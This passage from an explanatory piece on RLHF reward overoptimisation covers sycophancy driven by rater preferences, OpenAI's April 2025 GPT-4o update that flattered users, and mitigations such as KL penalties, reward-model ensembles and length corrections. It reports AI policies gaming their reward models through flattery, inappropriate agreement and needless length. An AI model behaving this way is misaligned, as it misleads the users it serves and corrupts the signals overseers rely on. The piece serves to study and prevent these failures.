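| KL penalty strength | Share of responses that agree |
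|---|---|
| before training | 50% |
| β = 4 | 48% |
| β = 1 | 70% |
| β = 0.25 | over 99.9% |

Gentle training makes this policy slightly more honest, and hard training makes it almost entirely sycophantic. The reward model is the same throughout.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average than responses that corrected the user. Best-of-n selection made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts.

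The most recent evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They graded responses in three sets of human comparisons and subtracted how often raters preferred the less agreeable response from how often they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

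For mistaken moral claims, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whom developers ask, and how, therefore seems to matter a great deal. Even appropriate agreement is risky, because a reward model trained mostly on examples where the user is right may learn to reward agreement in general.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

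OpenAI's training combined several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users liked the response. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the new signal. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

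OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. They included no test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reaction. It has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics look good.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the preference for agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response, since people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. Thumbs ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt. The GPT-4o episode fits the conjecture but doesn't test it.

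### How a polite reply can fail the user

Suppose the angry spreadsheet user insists that the formula is fine and the program is broken, but the formula divides by an empty cell. One reply apologises for the frustration, agrees that the program can be unreliable and suggests reinstalling it. Another calmly explains the mistake in the formula and corrects it.

Neither reply insults anyone or relies on a stereotype, so the first doesn't violate a guideline about abuse and bias. A rater can see its warmth immediately but has to check the formula to learn that its advice is useless. The user may like it too, until they reinstall the program and get the same error. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, warn that reward models may learn to favour longer or more polite responses regardless of their content.

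Guidelines that ask for kindness can make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading instructions based on 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small Llama model on a language model's grades. The trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the instructions emphasised these values than when they played them down. The researchers had picked the values because they seemed likely to have this effect. Values chosen at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it, so a courteous model doesn't have to be sycophantic. But developers need to reward accuracy separately, because rewarding good manners won't produce it.

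### Limiting how far the policy moves

The KL penalty, described earlier, is the standard protection against overoptimisation. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), training with the penalty remained stable, while a method that did not compare the policy with its starting point led to severe overoptimisation in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters reached similar KL divergences without immediately collapsing, so the safe amount of divergence differs between models.

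Gao and colleagues found less benefit from the penalty. In their experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty. The penalty made the policy stop after moving less, so ending training early would have worked as well. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The penalty also limits useful changes. When Ouyang and colleagues strengthened it to restore the performance InstructGPT had lost on public tests, the reward fell significantly, and performance on two of the tests still did not fully recover.

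Early stopping requires no extra training, but the developer has to know when to stop, and the training score doesn't show this because it keeps rising. A second reward model can give a warning, as in Anthropic's split test, and regular human comparisons are better still. Either check can fail if it has the same bias that training exploits, as happened in OpenAI's trial with users. Different qualities may also peak at different times, as harmlessness and helpfulness seem to have done in Anthropic's early policies, so one stopping point may not suit them all.

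### Fresh comparisons and several reward models

Fresh comparisons, which helped in Anthropic's controlled experiment described earlier, correct the reward model where it has become unreliable. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by:

b × d × log k

Five rounds would add about 1.6 × b × d. This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Fresh comparisons also don't correct the raters' own biases. OpenAI used fresh thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and they probably made the model worse.

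Developers can also train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. Suppose five reward models all give an honest reply a score of about 2, and give a strange reply 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 0.5. The strange reply has the higher average, 2.9 against about 2, but it loses if the developer ranks replies by their lowest score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes this rule and two alternatives: subtracting a penalty for disagreement, or averaging the reward models' weights into one network.

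*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that combining reward models helps reduce overoptimisation. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) found that cautious rules can reduce it substantially, particularly when many labels are wrong.

Using a group of reward models gives only partial protection because the models often make the same mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared groups that shared a base model with groups whose base models were pretrained separately. The separately pretrained groups worked better, but policies still learned to exploit errors that every member shared. For example, if all the raters preferred long answers, five reward models trained on their choices will probably all score long answers higher.

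### Correcting for length and agreement

When developers know about a bias, they can target it directly. For length, the simplest correction is a penalty. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses, for comparison, a version that subtracts 0.001 times the response's length from the reward. If length is counted in tokens, 1,000 extra tokens would lower the reward by 1 point. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists other options, such as balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in the data. A method called ODIN trains the reward model to produce separate scores for quality and length, then discards the length score.

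These corrections can work well. *Eliminating Inductive Bias* reports that removing length bias did not harm the trained models' reasoning or knowledge. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, the Qwen model's benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 when it was trained with rewards that accounted for length. Its responses averaged 1,178 tokens after training, almost exactly the same as before, so most of the extra length under standard training was unnecessary.

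But a correction may not carry over to new data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that on RewardBench 2, a correction for length bias instead raised the correlation between one reward model's scores and response length from 0.37 to 0.44. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that removing a single bias shifts the pressure of training to others. A policy that can no longer raise its score through length may produce more flattery or confident formatting.

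Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty needed to stop training from increasing sycophancy. It applies to responses that agree with false beliefs. In the example above with β = 1, subtracting 0.85 from the score of every such response would keep their share at 50%. The researchers haven't tested this exact penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

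The penalty requires a program that detects both a false belief and a response that endorses it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' language-model grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples. That is accurate enough to measure sycophancy, but a policy trained against such a grader could learn to exploit its errors. For instance, the policy might stop telling users that they are right but still not correct them.
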